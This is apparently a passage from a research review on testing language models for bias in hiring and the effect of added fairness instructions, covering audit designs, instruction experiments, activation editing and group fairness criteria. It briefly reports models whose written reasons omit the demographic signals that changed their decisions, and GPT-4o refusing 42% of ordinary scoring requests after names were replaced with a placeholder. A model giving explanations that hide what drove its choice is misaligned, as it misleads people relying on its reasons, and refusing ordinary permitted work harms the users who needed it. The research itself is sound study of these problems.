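If a test finds no bias, the model may be fair, or the test may have been unable to detect the problem. A *positive control* is a comparison in which the tester knows that a difference should appear. Glazko and colleagues had one when GPT-4 ranked the longer CV, which listed four extra unthemed honours, first ten times out of ten. This result showed that GPT-4 could detect and reward the extra items.

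*Minimal But Conditional* (2026) describes an audit of three current models. The researchers first used a check of this kind to confirm that the models could recognise real differences in candidates' quality. They then tried to provoke bias by weakening the candidates, making the prompt more casual and adding language about "culture fit". Effects of race and gender stayed very small throughout. The models preferred candidates who seemed more experienced, but most of that preference came from how the researchers had built the résumés. One of the three, an open-weight model (anyone can download and run it), also reacted to a few explicit signals of minority status.

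This positive control shows that the models were not ignoring the résumés, but it does not show how small a group penalty the audit could have detected. To find that out, a tester would have to plant a penalty of known size, for instance by telling the model to take two points off every candidate from one group, and check that the audit detects it. In *PopResume*, Yu, Park and Moon (2026) suggest a version of this check for their own method, using deliberately biased models, but leave it to future work.

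### Candidates the rules cannot compare fairly

Most real candidates have different strengths. For example, one applicant might have a degree and three years of experience, while another has no degree but seven years of experience and a professional certificate. Neither has everything the other has, so neither rule applies.

The more qualifications a job has, the less often one candidate in a pair will match or beat the other on all of them. Suppose a job has n relevant qualifications and each candidate has a 50% chance of holding each one, independently of the others. The chance that one candidate in a random pair has everything the other has is 2 × (3/4)ⁿ − (1/2)ⁿ, which is 44% for five qualifications and 11% for ten. Real qualifications tend to go together, which raises these figures, but an equal-or-better test still leaves out many of the choices a recruiter has to make. Those choices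 depend most on the employer's own values, and bias might affect them most too.

The rules create a different problem for people whose past exclusion left them with fewer qualifications. Suppose a disabled candidate has the same degree as another applicant but two years' less experience, because earlier employers turned her down. The first rule requires the evaluator to prefer the other applicant. A model could follow both rules perfectly and still pass on the effects of those earlier rejections. A high validity score doesn't settle whether an employer should make allowance for this, which is a question of policy and law.

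An equal-or-better test also cannot show whether a model punishes a career gap more heavily when the candidate is disabled. To find out, a tester needs four résumés, with and without the gap and with and without the signal. (Some tests do give the marked candidate the weaker résumé, but mainly to check whether a model favours the group too much.)

### When the gap depends on how strong both candidates are

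In 1993 the economists James Heckman and Peter Siegelman showed that a paired test can find discrimination where there is none, or miss it where it exists, even when the applications are perfectly matched. *Detecting Discrimination in Audit and Correspondence Studies* (Neumark, 2012) explains the problem and offers a partial solution.

An employer sees some of an applicant's merit on the CV and has to guess the rest. Suppose the employer believes that the hidden part averages zero in both groups, but varies more in group A (a standard deviation of 10 points) than in group B (5 points). The employer interviews anyone whose total merit seems to reach 70. In Neumark's model, the chance of an interview is

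Φ((merit on the CV − penalty − 70) ÷ standard deviation)

where Φ gives the share of a normal distribution that lies below a value. The penalty is whatever the employer takes off for belonging to the group, and is zero for group A.

| Merit on the CV | Group A | Group B, no penalty | Group B, 5-point penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 15.9% | 2.3% | 0.1% |
| 70 | 50.0% | 50.0% | 15.9% |
| 80 | 84.1% | 97.7% | 84.1% |

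When the employer applies no penalty, a tester who sends out weak CVs finds a large gap against group B, and one who sends out strong CVs finds a gap in its favour. An applicant with a weak CV gets an interview only if they might have exceptional hidden merit, which is more likely in group A because hidden merit varies more there. With a strong CV, the employer's only worry is exceptionally poor hidden merit, which is also more likely in group A. In the last column, the employer takes 5 points off everyone in group B, yet a test with strong CVs shows no gap.

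The tester gets a different result for each level of CV quality, even if an employer who relies on beliefs about how much a group varies counts as discriminating.

Neumark's solution is to vary the quality of the applications within the test. When merit rises from 60 to 80, group A's interview rate rises from 15.9% to 84.1%, or two standard deviations on the normal curve (from −1 to +1). In the last column, group B's rate rises from 0.1% to 84.1%, or four standard deviations (from −3 to +1). The same 20 points of merit have twice the effect in group B, so its hidden merit must vary half as much. The tester can then work out that group A has an even chance of an interview at a merit of 70 and group B at 75, so the penalty is 5 points.

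The method assumes that hidden merit follows a normal distribution and that a qualification adds the same amount of perceived merit in both groups. Neumark and Rich (2019), in *Do Field Experiments on Labor and Housing Markets Overstate Discrimination?*, applied it to the ten earlier experiments that had suitable data. The housing results were robust to the correction. In the labour-market experiments, just over half of the estimates fell to near zero, lost statistical significance or changed sign. Some may have lost significance only because the correction makes estimates less precise.

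Any yes-or-no decision with a cut-off can produce gaps between groups that grow, shrink or reverse with the quality of the résumés, whether or not the language model holds beliefs about hidden merit. Testers can avoid much of this problem by recording scores before applying any cut-off and by using weak, average and strong résumés.

### Varying many qualifications at once

Hoffmann, Jouffroy and colleagues (2026), who work for Malt, a European marketplace for freelancers, did both in *Evaluating LLM Behavior in Hiring*. They used a *factorial design*, which combines every chosen value of each attribute with every value of the others. They varied skills, experience, daily rate, reputation on the platform, working arrangements, previous employers, education and name. This produced 10,800 profiles of software developers, and they paired each with 16 project descriptions. Gemini 2.0 Flash rated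 each of the 172,800 combinations three times on a ten-point scale of how likely the freelancer was to be hired.

Having one year of experience when the project called for five lowered a candidate's score by 2.25 points. No reputation on the platform lowered it by 1.2 points, and unrelated technical skills by 0.7. On average, female and Arabic names made almost no difference (0.002 and 0.001 points, both in the candidate's favour).

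The model weighed the same facts slightly differently for different people, which the averages did not show. When both men matched the project perfectly, the Arabic-named man scored 0.026 points lower than the European-named man. He scored about 0.045 points higher when both had too little experience, and about 0.094 points lower when both lacked a reputation. These gaps are tiny compared with the typical variation in scores of 1.3 points, but which man scores higher depends on the profile the tester starts from. The gaps also conflict with Neumark's assumption that a qualification counts equally in both groups.

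Names had more influence when the model ranked three profiles together than when it scored them one at a time. For writers of search-engine content, the other occupation Hoffmann and colleagues tested, female names lowered the score on average.

The penalties for missing experience and reputation were far larger than any effect of a name. A freelancer whom clients had avoided because of a disability would receive both penalties, even if the profile never mentioned the disability. Adding an instruction to ignore disability would not reduce either penalty.

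A factorial design gives every combination equal weight, including ones that rarely occur. Yu and colleagues instead built 60,884 résumés to match the American workforce in five occupations. They took sex, race, age, state and education from a census survey, estimated years of experience from a long-running household study, and drew names from official records. Seven models scored the résumés. The researchers then statistically split the score gap between groups into one part due to education and experience and another due to names and addresses. For example, men might gain 3 points from longer experience and lose 1 because of their names, for an overall lead of 2.

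Both parts were present in 53 of the 120 combinations of model, occupation, résumé format and group comparison. In six others, opposing effects cancelled out, so an overall comparison would have shown no gap.

Yu and colleagues also report "direct" discrimination in 49 of the 80 cases without a photograph or any explicit mention of sex or race. This is puzzling because a model given only a résumé has to infer a candidate's sex from something on it, such as the name, and the name already has its own path in the analysis. The researchers grouped variables with many values into broader categories, so some of the names' effect may have been counted as direct.

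Kohler-Hausmann's objection also applies to this method. A 2019 essay in Phenomenal World points out that such analyses still switch race on and off in a diagram and only follow the consequences along more paths.

The method also requires someone to decide which paths are legitimate. Yu and colleagues treat years of experience as a job-related reason for a gap, so a gap due to a shorter work history counts as permissible even if discrimination shortened that history. They acknowledge that this is a value judgement and that others could sort the variables differently. The census sample also includes only people who currently have a job, so it omits anyone whom employers have shut out of work altogether, and re-sorting the variables cannot fix that.

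## What an added instruction does to a model's evaluations

An added instruction doesn't remove anything from the résumé, so the model still receives the candidate's name, clubs and awards. The customised GPT's instruction more than doubled how often the marked résumés ranked first, but tests of other instructions, mostly for gender and racial bias, have usually found smaller or less reliable effects.

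### Five things an instruction can tell a model to do

The most direct approach is to tell the model to ignore the attribute. In a Japanese-language test, Hoffstedde, Hirota and colleagues (2026), in *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions*, told five models to "completely disregard the candidate's name and gender". This could work if a model has learned in training to connect such phrases with judging on qualifications alone. It could also backfire, because naming the attribute might make the model give it more weight or overcorrect. These explanations are conjecture, and experiments can measure how the scores change much more easily than they can show why.

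An instruction can also invoke the law. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, reminded models that "it's illegal to discriminate against applicants based on gender, race, or pregnancy". A legal warning may make a model more cautious, but it doesn't identify which candidates are getting an unfair advantage. Much writing about discrimination law concerns women and minorities who were treated unfairly, so a model might respond by treating female and minority candidates more generously. Tamkin, Askell and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating and Mitigating Discrimination in Language Model Decisions*, tried to prevent this with a longer warning that rules out discrimination in favour of historically disadvantaged groups as well as against them.

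Another of Karvonen and Marks's instructions tells the model to "double-check your assessment for hidden assumptions", and to ask whether a requirement the candidate lacks is necessary for the job. The model may be unable to detect what influenced its own answer, as the first part requires. Questioning the requirements may also change the standard for all candidates. With this wording, Claude Sonnet 4 recommended interviews for 92% of candidates in a simple test, compared with 79% to 84% under three other instructions. In a stricter test, Gemma-2 27B recommended interviews for 42% with this wording, compared with 58% to 77% under the others.

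Instructions that promote inclusive values, such as the customised GPT's appeal to disability justice, might lead a model to give a disability award the credit it deserves. They might also lead it to prefer candidates because of their group. If the model already favours that group, such an instruction could widen the gap between groups.

Finally, the prompt can require the model to give reasons before its answer. If the model first writes about the candidate's qualifications, that text becomes part of its input and can influence the answer. But a model that already favours one candidate may write reasons that support that preference.

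Real instructions often mix these elements, so a test of one wording seldom shows which part made the difference.

### From plain prompts to realistic ones

In 2023, adding an instruction seemed to be an easy way to reduce bias. According to Karvonen and Marks, Tamkin and colleagues varied only the person's demographic details in paragraph-long scenarios about hiring, credit and other decisions, and found that a simple instruction removed most of the bias. Veldanda and colleagues reached a similar conclusion by changing names on real résumés.

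Karvonen and Marks tested whether such results would hold in prompts closer to what an employer might write. They took about 110 to 120 real résumés from information technology and gave each one names and pronouns suggesting a Black or White man or woman. Seven models then answered yes or no to an interview. Every prompt contained one of four instructions:

- the legal reminder
- Tamkin and colleagues' warning against discrimination in either direction
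- the request to check for hidden assumptions
- a long statement on neutrality, which says that favouring a group replaces one bias with another

The plain prompts contained little else. The realistic ones added the company's name, the job's location and a description of the company's culture taken from its public careers page.

The table shows the interview rate for Black candidates minus the rate for White candidates, in percentage points. The plain-prompt column averages the results for all four instructions, and the other columns show the result for each instruction when the prompt includes details about Meta.

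| Model | Plain prompt | Meta: legal reminder | Meta: either-direction warning | Meta: hidden assumptions | Meta: neutrality statement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2 27B | 0.5 | 3.5 | 1.8 | 0.4 | 2.8 |
| Gemma-3 12B | −0.7 | 12.6 | 9.9 | 7.2 | 11.5 |
| Gemma-3 27B | 0.5 | 4.5 | 4.1 | 4.1 | 2.8 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 1.9 | 14.4 | 4.1 | 14.9 | 13.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 1.1 | 11.3 | 7.1 | 7.5 | 9.6 |
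| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.5 | 6.2 | 10.8 | 5.4 | 11.3 |
| GPT-4o | 1.1 | 1.3 | 7.1 | 9.6 | 8.3 |

With plain prompts, the average racial gap was under 2 points in every model. With the Meta details, it ranged from about 2 points in Gemma-2 27B to almost 12 in Mistral Small 24B. Gender gaps were generally smaller and favoured women, although GPT-4o's already averaged 3.8 points with plain prompts.

No instruction was best overall, and each of the four produced the smallest gap in at least one model. The either-direction warning worked much better than the others in Mistral Small 24B, but it left Gemini 2.5 Flash with a gap twice as large as the hidden-assumptions wording did. Some of these differences may be chance, since one percentage point is only two or three answers.

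Both the either-direction warning and the neutrality statement tell the model not to favour a disadvantaged group, yet Black candidates had the higher rate in every model under both. Karvonen and Marks suspected that the diversity language on Meta's careers page was the cause, but gaps of similar size remained when they removed it and retested the three commercial models. Details from General Motors and Palantir also produced gaps in the same direction.

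Karvonen and Marks conclude that realistic context stops the instructions from working. Their experiment cannot quite establish this, because every prompt included an instruction and there was no baseline without one. If an instruction cut the gap from 10 points to 2 in a plain prompt and from 20 to 12 in a realistic one, the remaining gap would be six times as large in the realistic prompt, even though the instruction removed 8 points both times. The results do show that a small gap in a plain test, with an instruction in place, does not guarantee a small gap in use.

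The cut-off also explains part of the increase. Mistral Small 24B accepted 87% of candidates with plain prompts and only 40% with the Meta details, which probably left more candidates close to the line between yes and no. If the model's underlying scores follow a normal distribution, the preference that gives a 1.9-point gap at 87% would give about 3.4 points at 40%, but the actual gap was 11.6 points. The cut-off explains even less of the increase for Claude Sonnet 4. It accepted 79% of candidates with a plain prompt and the legal reminder, with a racial gap of 0.5 points, and 82% with the Meta details and the hidden-assumptions wording, with a gap of 7.5 points.

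### Telling models to disregard a Japanese name

Hoffstedde and colleagues did include a baseline. They converted 60 American résumés from finance and healthcare into the standard Japanese format and paired each with 12 male and 12 female first names, all with the surname Sato. Each candidate applied for two jobs, one senior and one junior. Five models scored the candidates from 1 to 10 under three conditions: the baseline, an instruction to disregard name and gender, and automatic removal of the name. That makes 60 × 24 × 2 × 5 × 3 = 43,200 requests.

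At baseline, women scored 0.162 points higher than men with the same résumé, equivalent to one extra point in about one in six comparisons. With the instruction, the advantage was 0.137 points, or 15% smaller.

To find out whether this reduction could be chance, the researchers used an *interaction test*. In simplified form, it fits this equation to all the scores:

score = a + b × female + c × instruction + d × female × instruction

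Here "female" is 1 for a woman's name and 0 for a man's, and "instruction" is 1 when the prompt contains the instruction. A woman's advantage is b without the instruction and b + d with it, so the interaction, d, is the instruction's effect on the gap. The instruction's effect on men's scores is c. Scores for the same résumé, model or pair of names tend to be alike, and the full analysis accounts for this.

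The estimate of d was −0.023, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.068 to +0.021. This interval corresponds to anything from a 42% reduction in the gap to a 13% increase, which rules out complete removal of the bias but not a useful reduction. Hoffstedde and colleagues' statement that the instruction produced "no meaningful reduction" is therefore a little too strong.

The results for single models need the same care. Hoffstedde and colleagues report these as standardised effects, meaning the average difference between the woman's and man's scores divided by how much that difference varies. With the added instruction, the effect fell from 0.383 to 0.287 in GPT-4o, from 0.310 to 0.242 in Gemini 2.5 Flash and from 0.153 to 0.081 in DeepSeek-V3. In Llama 3.3 70B it rose from 0.072, which was not statistically significant, to 0.125, which was. This doesn't establish that the instruction created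 a bias, because a small change can make a result significant. The confidence intervals with and without the instruction overlap widely in all four models.

The experiment covered one wording, and each request ran once. Another instruction might do better, as Hoffstedde and colleagues acknowledge.

### Telling models not to penalise cautious speech

How a candidate speaks can also trigger bias. *I Think, Therefore I Am Under-Qualified?* (Kharchenko, Roosta and colleagues, 2025) studied *hedging*, the use of phrases such as "I think" or "perhaps". It cites research in which women used 22.1 hedges per 1,000 words in job interviews and men used 20.3.

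The researchers wrote a confident and a hedged answer to each of 100 interview questions for software engineers. Seven models, most of them small, rated the answers from 1 to 5 in simulated ten-question interviews, 20 for each style. Confident answers averaged 3.28 and hedged ones 2.61, a gap of 0.67 points.

The added instruction was to consider whether hedging had influenced a rating, and to rate equally strong answers the same. The average gap fell by 10.5%, from 0.666 to 0.596. Much of this came from DeepSeek R1 1.5B, where the gap fell from 0.390 to 0.220. The gap hardly changed in Llama 3.1 8B, and it grew in Command R+ (from 0.605 to 0.630) and OLMoE (from 0.640 to 0.715).

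A longer version of the instruction added three pairs of answers that deserve equal ratings and told the model to explain its thinking. The average gap fell to 0.516, 23% below the baseline. Most of the extra improvement came from OLMoE, whose gap fell to 0.160. For Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B, the gap was wider with the longer version than with no instruction. Kharchenko and colleagues added the examples and the request for an explanation together, so their separate effects are unknown.

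Some of the gap may also be legitimate. Kharchenko and colleagues checked by hand that the answers in each pair had the same content, but one published pair appears to differ. Asked about handling several projects, the confident candidate uses task-management tools, sets priorities and allocates time. The hedged candidate tries to prioritise by urgency and impact while keeping track of deadlines. Only the first answer mentions a tool, so a fair evaluator could rate them differently, and an instruction that left a gap would not necessarily have failed.

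### Asking for reasons first

Karvonen and Marks also ran their Meta prompts with a request for one or two sentences of reasoning before the answer. The average racial gap fell from 8.4 points to 0.1 in Gemini 2.5 Flash, and from 6.6 to 3.8 in GPT-4o. Acceptance rates also rose, from 49% to 87% in Gemini and from 59% to 80% in GPT-4o, which would probably narrow the gap somewhat by itself.

The researchers then told the models to accept only candidates in roughly the top 10%. Gemini's gap rose to 7.4 points and GPT-4o's to 4.6. GPT-4o's interview rates were now so low that a small gap in points could be a large relative difference. Under the hidden-assumptions wording, it accepted 12.6% of Black candidates and 6.3% of White candidates, a gap of 6.3 points but an impact ratio of 0.5.

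Karvonen and Marks searched the written reasons for references to race or gender, by keyword and with GPT-4o, and found none. They also examined Claude Sonnet 4, which can write out longer reasoning before it answers. In one setting it favoured Black and female candidates by 10 to 11 points, and its decision on 63 résumés changed when the demographic signal changed. Its reasoning did not mention race or gender in any of these cases.

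In one published example, Claude evaluated the same résumé under the names "Tamika Williams" and "Todd Baker". Both times it noted long technical experience, a mostly military background and a dated format. It judged Williams worth an interview "despite some format issues" but rejected Baker, partly because of the format. Either explanation would seem sensible to a recruiter who read only that one, so the recruiter would have no reason to suspect bias.

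A larger test found no benefit from asking for reasons. For *Small Changes, Big Impact*, Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026) wrote 100 résumés without names for real job advertisements in Singapore. They made 40 versions of each by adding languages, activities, volunteering and hobbies that suggested one of eight combinations of ethnicity and gender. Eighteen models compared each version with the original, which lacked these details, and also scored all the résumés separately. The researchers ran both tasks with and without a request for two or three sentences of explanation before the verdict.

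In the direct comparisons, the difference in win rate between the most and least favoured groups, averaged over the models, was 6.5 points when the models weren't asked for reasons and 7.2 when they were. For the separate scores, Tan and colleagues counted how often at least one of a group's résumés got the top score for a job. The difference between groups was 6.3 points without a request for reasons and 7.2 with one. The differences shrank for some models and grew for others, and none of the tests for a consistent direction was significant. These results give no good grounds to expect that asking for reasons will reduce bias, but they don't show that it generally increases bias.

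Gerszberg, Hamori and Lo (2026), in *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models*, tested a request for reasons and a statement encouraging diversity, equity and inclusion. Neither consistently produced less gender bias than the baseline. Both did best on pay, where the models favoured men. A diversity statement would do best there if it simply pushed a model towards women, since the push would help only where women are behind. But the request for reasons, which does not favour women, also did best on pay, so this explanation is at most partial.

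### A single sentence about fairness on newer models

*RupeeBias* (Nair, Talaviya and colleagues, 2026) tested more recent models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4, with a very short instruction: "Please ensure your response is fair and unbiased." The task was salary advice rather than screening. Computer-science graduates in India, identical except for one stated characteristic such as caste, religion, disability or home town, asked what pay to expect. The questions were in English and in Hinglish, a mixture of Hindi and English.

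The difference between two answers is measured as a percentage of their average. If one graduate gets an estimate of 9 and another 11, the difference is 2 ÷ 10, or 20%. With the added sentence, the average difference fell in seven of nine models in English and eight of nine in Hinglish. Sarvam 105B, an Indian model, had the largest fall in English, from 46.8% to 34.9%. The difference also fell clearly in GPT-5.4, but it grew in both languages in GLM 5.1.

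These are among the better results for a short instruction, but the measure makes them hard to interpret. It doesn't take into account which graduate got the higher figure, so random variation between answers counts as bias. An instruction that made a model's answers more consistent would lower the measured bias even if the model's preferences stayed the same.

This matters most for Sarvam 105B. Nair and colleagues also measured how consistently each model ranked the groups from one question to the next, on a scale from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (the same order every time). Sarvam scored only about 0.12 in each language across the whole benchmark. Inconsistent ranking probably explains much of its large baseline difference, and perhaps much of the improvement.

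### Taking the signal out of the résumé

Instead of telling a model to ignore a name, an employer can delete it. In the third condition of the Japanese study, a privacy filter replaced every candidate's name with the same placeholder. Women's advantage fell by 0.135 points, from 0.139 to almost nothing. (The baseline is lower here because this analysis leaves out GPT-4o.)

The result was inevitable because the male and female versions of each prompt differed only in the name, and removing it made them identical. Even so, the two scores differed in 17% of these identical pairs, although Hoffstedde and colleagues had set the temperature to 0.

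Name removal also led GPT-4o to refuse 42% of requests that contained the placeholder, so the analysis had to exclude it. An employer using the same filter and model might have lost evaluations for a large share of its applicants.

Real résumés contain many other clues. In the Singapore study, no résumé had a name, but models asked to guess the candidate's ethnicity and gender scored 0.93 to 1.00 for ethnicity and 0.91 to 0.98 for gender, on an accuracy measure that runs from 0 to 1. They inferred ethnicity mostly from the languages listed, and gender from activities, volunteering and hobbies. When Tan and colleagues removed all the added details, Gemini 3 Flash's score for ethnicity fell from 0.97 to 0.13. The models also treated the groups differently: Chinese and White men generally did best, and Indian and Malay women worst.

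These clues were deliberately strong and stereotyped, so the figures probably overstate what a model could infer from a typical résumé. But a single line can have an effect. Karvonen and Marks removed identifying details from their résumés and added membership of a college's alumni network. When the prompt included the Meta details, Mistral Small 24B favoured alumni of two historically Black colleges over alumni of two mostly White ones by an average of 7.6 points.

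Deletion is even less suited to disability, because the signal may be an honour, and deleting it would also remove evidence of merit. A filter could replace "National Association of Deaf Students" with a general phrase, but it would have to recognise every such organisation and leave the rest of the line intact.

### Editing the model's internal representation

Karvonen and Marks propose changing how the model processes a résumé without changing the résumé itself. A language model passes text through a series of layers, each of which represents every word or word fragment as a long list of numbers called an *activation*. Earlier research found that some concepts correspond roughly to a direction in these lists, so that moving along the direction means more or less of the concept. The method finds one direction for race and another for gender, then holds every activation at a neutral point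 on each.

For race, it works as follows:

1. Run the model on short scenarios about White people and about Black people, and average the activations for each group at each layer.
2. Subtract one average from the other. Divide each number in the result by how much that number normally varies, then rescale the whole list to length 1. This is the race direction, u.
3. Find where each group's average falls along u, and take the midpoint, b.
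4. When the model reads a résumé, measure where each activation v falls along u, and move it to b.

The last step is v′ = v − (v·u − b)u, where v·u is the activation's position along the direction and b is the midpoint between the two groups' averages. If those averages are 6 and 2, the midpoint is 4, so activations at 5.5 and 3 both move to 4. Everything at right angles to the direction stays the same, ideally including the model's representation of the candidate's skills. The midpoint matters because a simpler version that moved activations to zero left the Gemma-3 models unable to give valid answers.

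The researchers tested this on the four models in the table whose internals are public. With the Meta details, Mistral Small 24B's average racial gap fell from 11.6 points in favour of Black candidates to 0.6 in favour of White ones. Gemma-3 12B's fell from 10.3 to 0.2. Average gaps stayed below 2.5 points in every setting, though some gaps for single instructions reached 5.4. The method also reduced the gap between colleges, even though the researchers had found the race direction from unrelated scenarios.

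This is also the best available evidence on what the instructions had failed to do. The same four instructions were in the prompts before and after the edit. Since removing information related to race almost closed the gap, the models must have been using that information despite the instructions. (The direction may carry more than race, so the edit could have removed other things that go with it.)

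Acceptance rates can become more equal in different ways. With the legal reminder, Mistral Small 24B accepted 30% of White candidates and 44% of Black candidates. After the edit, it accepted 30% and 27%. The gap narrowed because fewer Black candidates got interviews. In Gemma-3 12B, the rates rose from 43% for White candidates and 56% for Black candidates to more than 70% for both. The edit also lowered scores on a general knowledge test by 0.1 to 3.7 percentage points.

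Most employers could not use the method today because it requires access to a model's activations, which companies that sell models online do not normally give their customers. Karvonen and Marks tested it only on Black and White candidates and on men and women. Disability would be harder to address, because a single direction is unlikely to capture deafness, depression and autism together.

Further training is another option for those who can change the model. Kharchenko and colleagues trained five of their seven models to score hedged and confident answers alike. They report a 66% reduction in the gap, but this compares the average for the five trained models with a baseline for all seven. For the five alone, the average gap fell 59%, from 0.551 to 0.228, which is still far more than either instruction achieved. However, the training did not directly reward accurate scores, so a model can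 shrink the gap by giving every answer a similar rating.

Atwood, Scherrer and colleagues (2025), in *Inducing Group Fairness in Prompt-Based Language Model Decisions*, studied text classification rather than hiring. They too found that adapted versions of older fairness methods remained effective and that prompt-based methods needed more development.

### What predicts whether an instruction will work

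An instruction's wording alone does not reliably predict its effect, since the best of Karvonen and Marks's four instructions varied from model to model. Longer, more detailed instructions were not reliably better. The neutrality statement was by far the longest of the four, and on average it left the largest racial gap with the Meta details. Model size did not predict the effect in the hedging study, where the instruction cut the gap by 44% in a model with 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), by 2% in one with 8 billion and by 14% in one with 70 billion.

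Karvonen and Marks also looked for warning signs inside the models. Models with more internal features related to race or gender seemed to develop larger gaps in realistic prompts. But the researchers had few models to compare, and their attempts to predict which instructions would fail gave inconsistent results.

The effect of an added instruction probably depends on the direction of the baseline bias. An instruction that promotes a group can help when the model undervalues that group, as GPT-4 did with disabled candidates. Many newer models already slightly favour women and Black candidates, so the same kind of instruction could overcorrect. Direction alone does not predict whether an instruction will work, though, since the customised GPT's inclusive instruction did not help the Depression résumé.

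A test best predicts an instruction's effect when it closely resembles the real task. Adding company details, setting a stricter cut-off and asking for reasons each changed the size of the gap while the instruction stayed the same. An employer therefore learns most by testing its own prompt with and without the instruction, using its own job description and cut-off. It would need to repeat the test after switching models, because the same instruction reduced differences in GPT-5.4 but increased them in GLM 5.1.

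## "No group worse than before" as a test of fairness

An employer that runs its own prompt with and without an added instruction ends up with two selection rates for each group. It then has to decide whether the instruction made things better. Under the *no-group-worse criterion*, the instruction passes if this holds for every listed group g:

selection rate of g with the instruction ≥ selection rate of g at baseline

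Each group's rates with and without the instruction should come from the same candidates, vacancies and cut-off, so that only the instruction differs. An instruction that has no effect also passes this test, so a tester would normally want at least one group to gain as well.

The result of this test depends on which groups are compared. The comparison should include candidates without the group signal, since another group's gains may have come at their expense. It should also include subgroups. Suppose the interview rate for deaf candidates rises from 30% to 45%, while the rate for candidates with depression falls from 30% to 25%. If the two subgroups are the same size, their combined rate rises from 30% to 35%, so a comparison that treats disabled candidates as a single group would miss the loss.

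### Three cases

The criterion compares each group's selection rate only with that group's earlier rate. Three other common standards compare groups with each other. *Parity* requires equal selection rates, the *impact ratio* measures how far the rates are from equal, and a *maximin* rule prefers the option whose lowest group selection rate is highest. The table applies all four to invented results for two groups, A and B.

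| Case | Baseline (A, B) | With instruction (A, B) | No group worse? | Parity? | Impact ratio | Lowest rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20%, 40% | 25%, 70% | yes | no | 0.50 → 0.36 | 20% → 25% |
| 2 | 20%, 40% | 18%, 18% | no | yes | 0.50 → 1.00 | 20% → 18% |
| 3 | 40%, 50% | 45%, 45% | no | yes | 0.80 → 1.00 | 40% → 45% |

In Case 1 both groups gain, but B gains six times as many points as A, and the gap grows from 20 points to 45. If each group has 100 candidates, A's share of the people interviewed falls from 20 in 60 (33%) to 25 in 95 (26%), so group A may be worse off if everyone interviewed is competing for one job.

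In Case 2 the rates are equal, but everyone has a worse chance than before. In Case 3 the instruction closes a gap by raising one group's rate and lowering the other's. The change in Case 3 is an improvement by parity, the impact ratio and the maximin rule, and fails only the no-group-worse criterion.

None of the four standards measures whether the right people get interviews. An instruction to invite everybody would satisfy both the no-group-worse criterion and parity, because every group's interview rate would be 100%. The no-group-worse criterion can therefore be only one of several conditions, along with some check on the quality of the choices.

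### Groups and the people in them

Economists call a change a *Pareto improvement* if it makes at least one person better off and nobody worse off. The no-group-worse criterion is much weaker, because it covers only group totals. Suppose a model invites 40 of a group's 100 candidates at baseline. With the instruction, it invites 28 of those 40 plus 17 others, for a total of 45. The group's rate rises by 5 points, but 12 people lose an interview. *Preference-Informed Fairness* (2019) makes the general point that group measures protect only the "average" member and can allow blatant unfairness to individuals or even to large subgroups.

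A Pareto improvement would also have to leave the employer, and anyone else the decision affects, no worse off. No instruction could meet that standard for every individual decision, because rerunning the same prompt changes some answers. A tester can still count how many candidates in each group lose an invitation when the instruction is added, and compare that with the number who lose one between two baseline runs.

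### Relatives in machine learning

Machine-learning researchers have studied similar rules since at least 2017. Most of their work concerns *classifiers*, models that learn from past cases to sort new ones into categories such as "grant the loan" and "refuse".

Zafar, Valera and colleagues (2017), in *From Parity to Preference-based Notions of Fairness in Classification*, define a group's *benefit*, B, as the share of its members who get the favourable decision. In hiring, that is the selection rate. A classifier θ offers *preferred impact* over another classifier θ′ if, for every group z,

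B_z(θ) ≥ B_z(θ′)

The inequality is the same as in the no-group-worse criterion, but θ′ is now a classifier that gives all groups equal rates instead of the system already in use. Zafar and colleagues borrow this idea from bargaining theory, where two parties who cannot agree on a deal each get a fixed fallback, the disagreement point. Here the fallback is equal rates, so unequal rates are acceptable only if every group does at least as well as it would under equality.

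This change of starting point can reverse the result. Moving from rates of 20% and 40% to 18% for both groups fails the no-group-worse criterion. But if the starting point is 18% for both groups, moving to 20% and 40% is an improvement because both groups do better. If an equal-rates classifier could give both groups 30%, neither A's original 20% nor its 25% in Case 1 would be enough.

Zafar and colleagues choose the most accurate classifier among those that satisfy the inequalities, so simply accepting everybody would not be enough. They also propose a rule called *preferred treatment*, under which no group would get a higher rate if its members presented themselves as another group. A paired résumé test measures something very close to this. If a résumé does better under a White name than under a Black one, Black applicants would gain by changing their names.

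The criterion most similar to no-group-worse comes from medicine. In *Fairness without Harm*, Ustun, Liu and Parkes (2019) start with a *pooled* classifier, which is trained on all patients together and ignores their group membership. They then train separate classifiers for different groups and require each to be at least as accurate for its own group as the pooled classifier. They call this condition *rationality*, since a group that did worse would have good reason to prefer the pooled classifier. As in preferred treatment, they also require that no group would do better with another group's classifier.

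One of their examples shows why this can be better than parity. The same features predict opposite outcomes in groups A and B. Because A has slightly more cases, the pooled classifier learns A's pattern and misclassifies 33% of group A and 67% of group B. Requiring equal accuracy would give both groups an error rate of 50%, which helps B but hurts A. Using a separate classifier for each group gives both an error rate of 33%, so B gains more and A does no worse than with the pooled classifier.

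Patients and doctors both want an accurate diagnosis, but a job applicant wants the interview even if an accurate assessment would lead to a rejection. Accuracy is therefore a poor measure of what a group of applicants wants. Ustun and colleagues do not recommend their approach for hiring, where their introduction treats parity as appropriate because a model that treats groups differently may perpetuate wrongful discrimination.

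Their results also include a real example of Case 1. On data about sleep apnoea, training separate models for all six groups broke neither condition, and one group's accuracy rose by 13.7 percentage points. But the difference in accuracy between the best-served and worst-served groups grew by 12.5 points. Ustun and colleagues' own method, which decides step by step which groups to separate, shrank that difference by 6.8 points on the same data. They apply their conditions to the smallest groups they can define, such as older women, because splitting people by a single attribute sometimes harmed smaller groups within each half.

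A rule against harming any group can also result in no change to the model. *Achieving Fairness Without Harm via Selective Demographic Experts* (2025) reports that, on a set of skin-lesion images, separate classifiers for each sex or age group did no better than the ordinary model, so every group kept the ordinary model. *Demographic-Agnostic Fairness without Harm* (2025) extends the approach to data with no record of each person's group.

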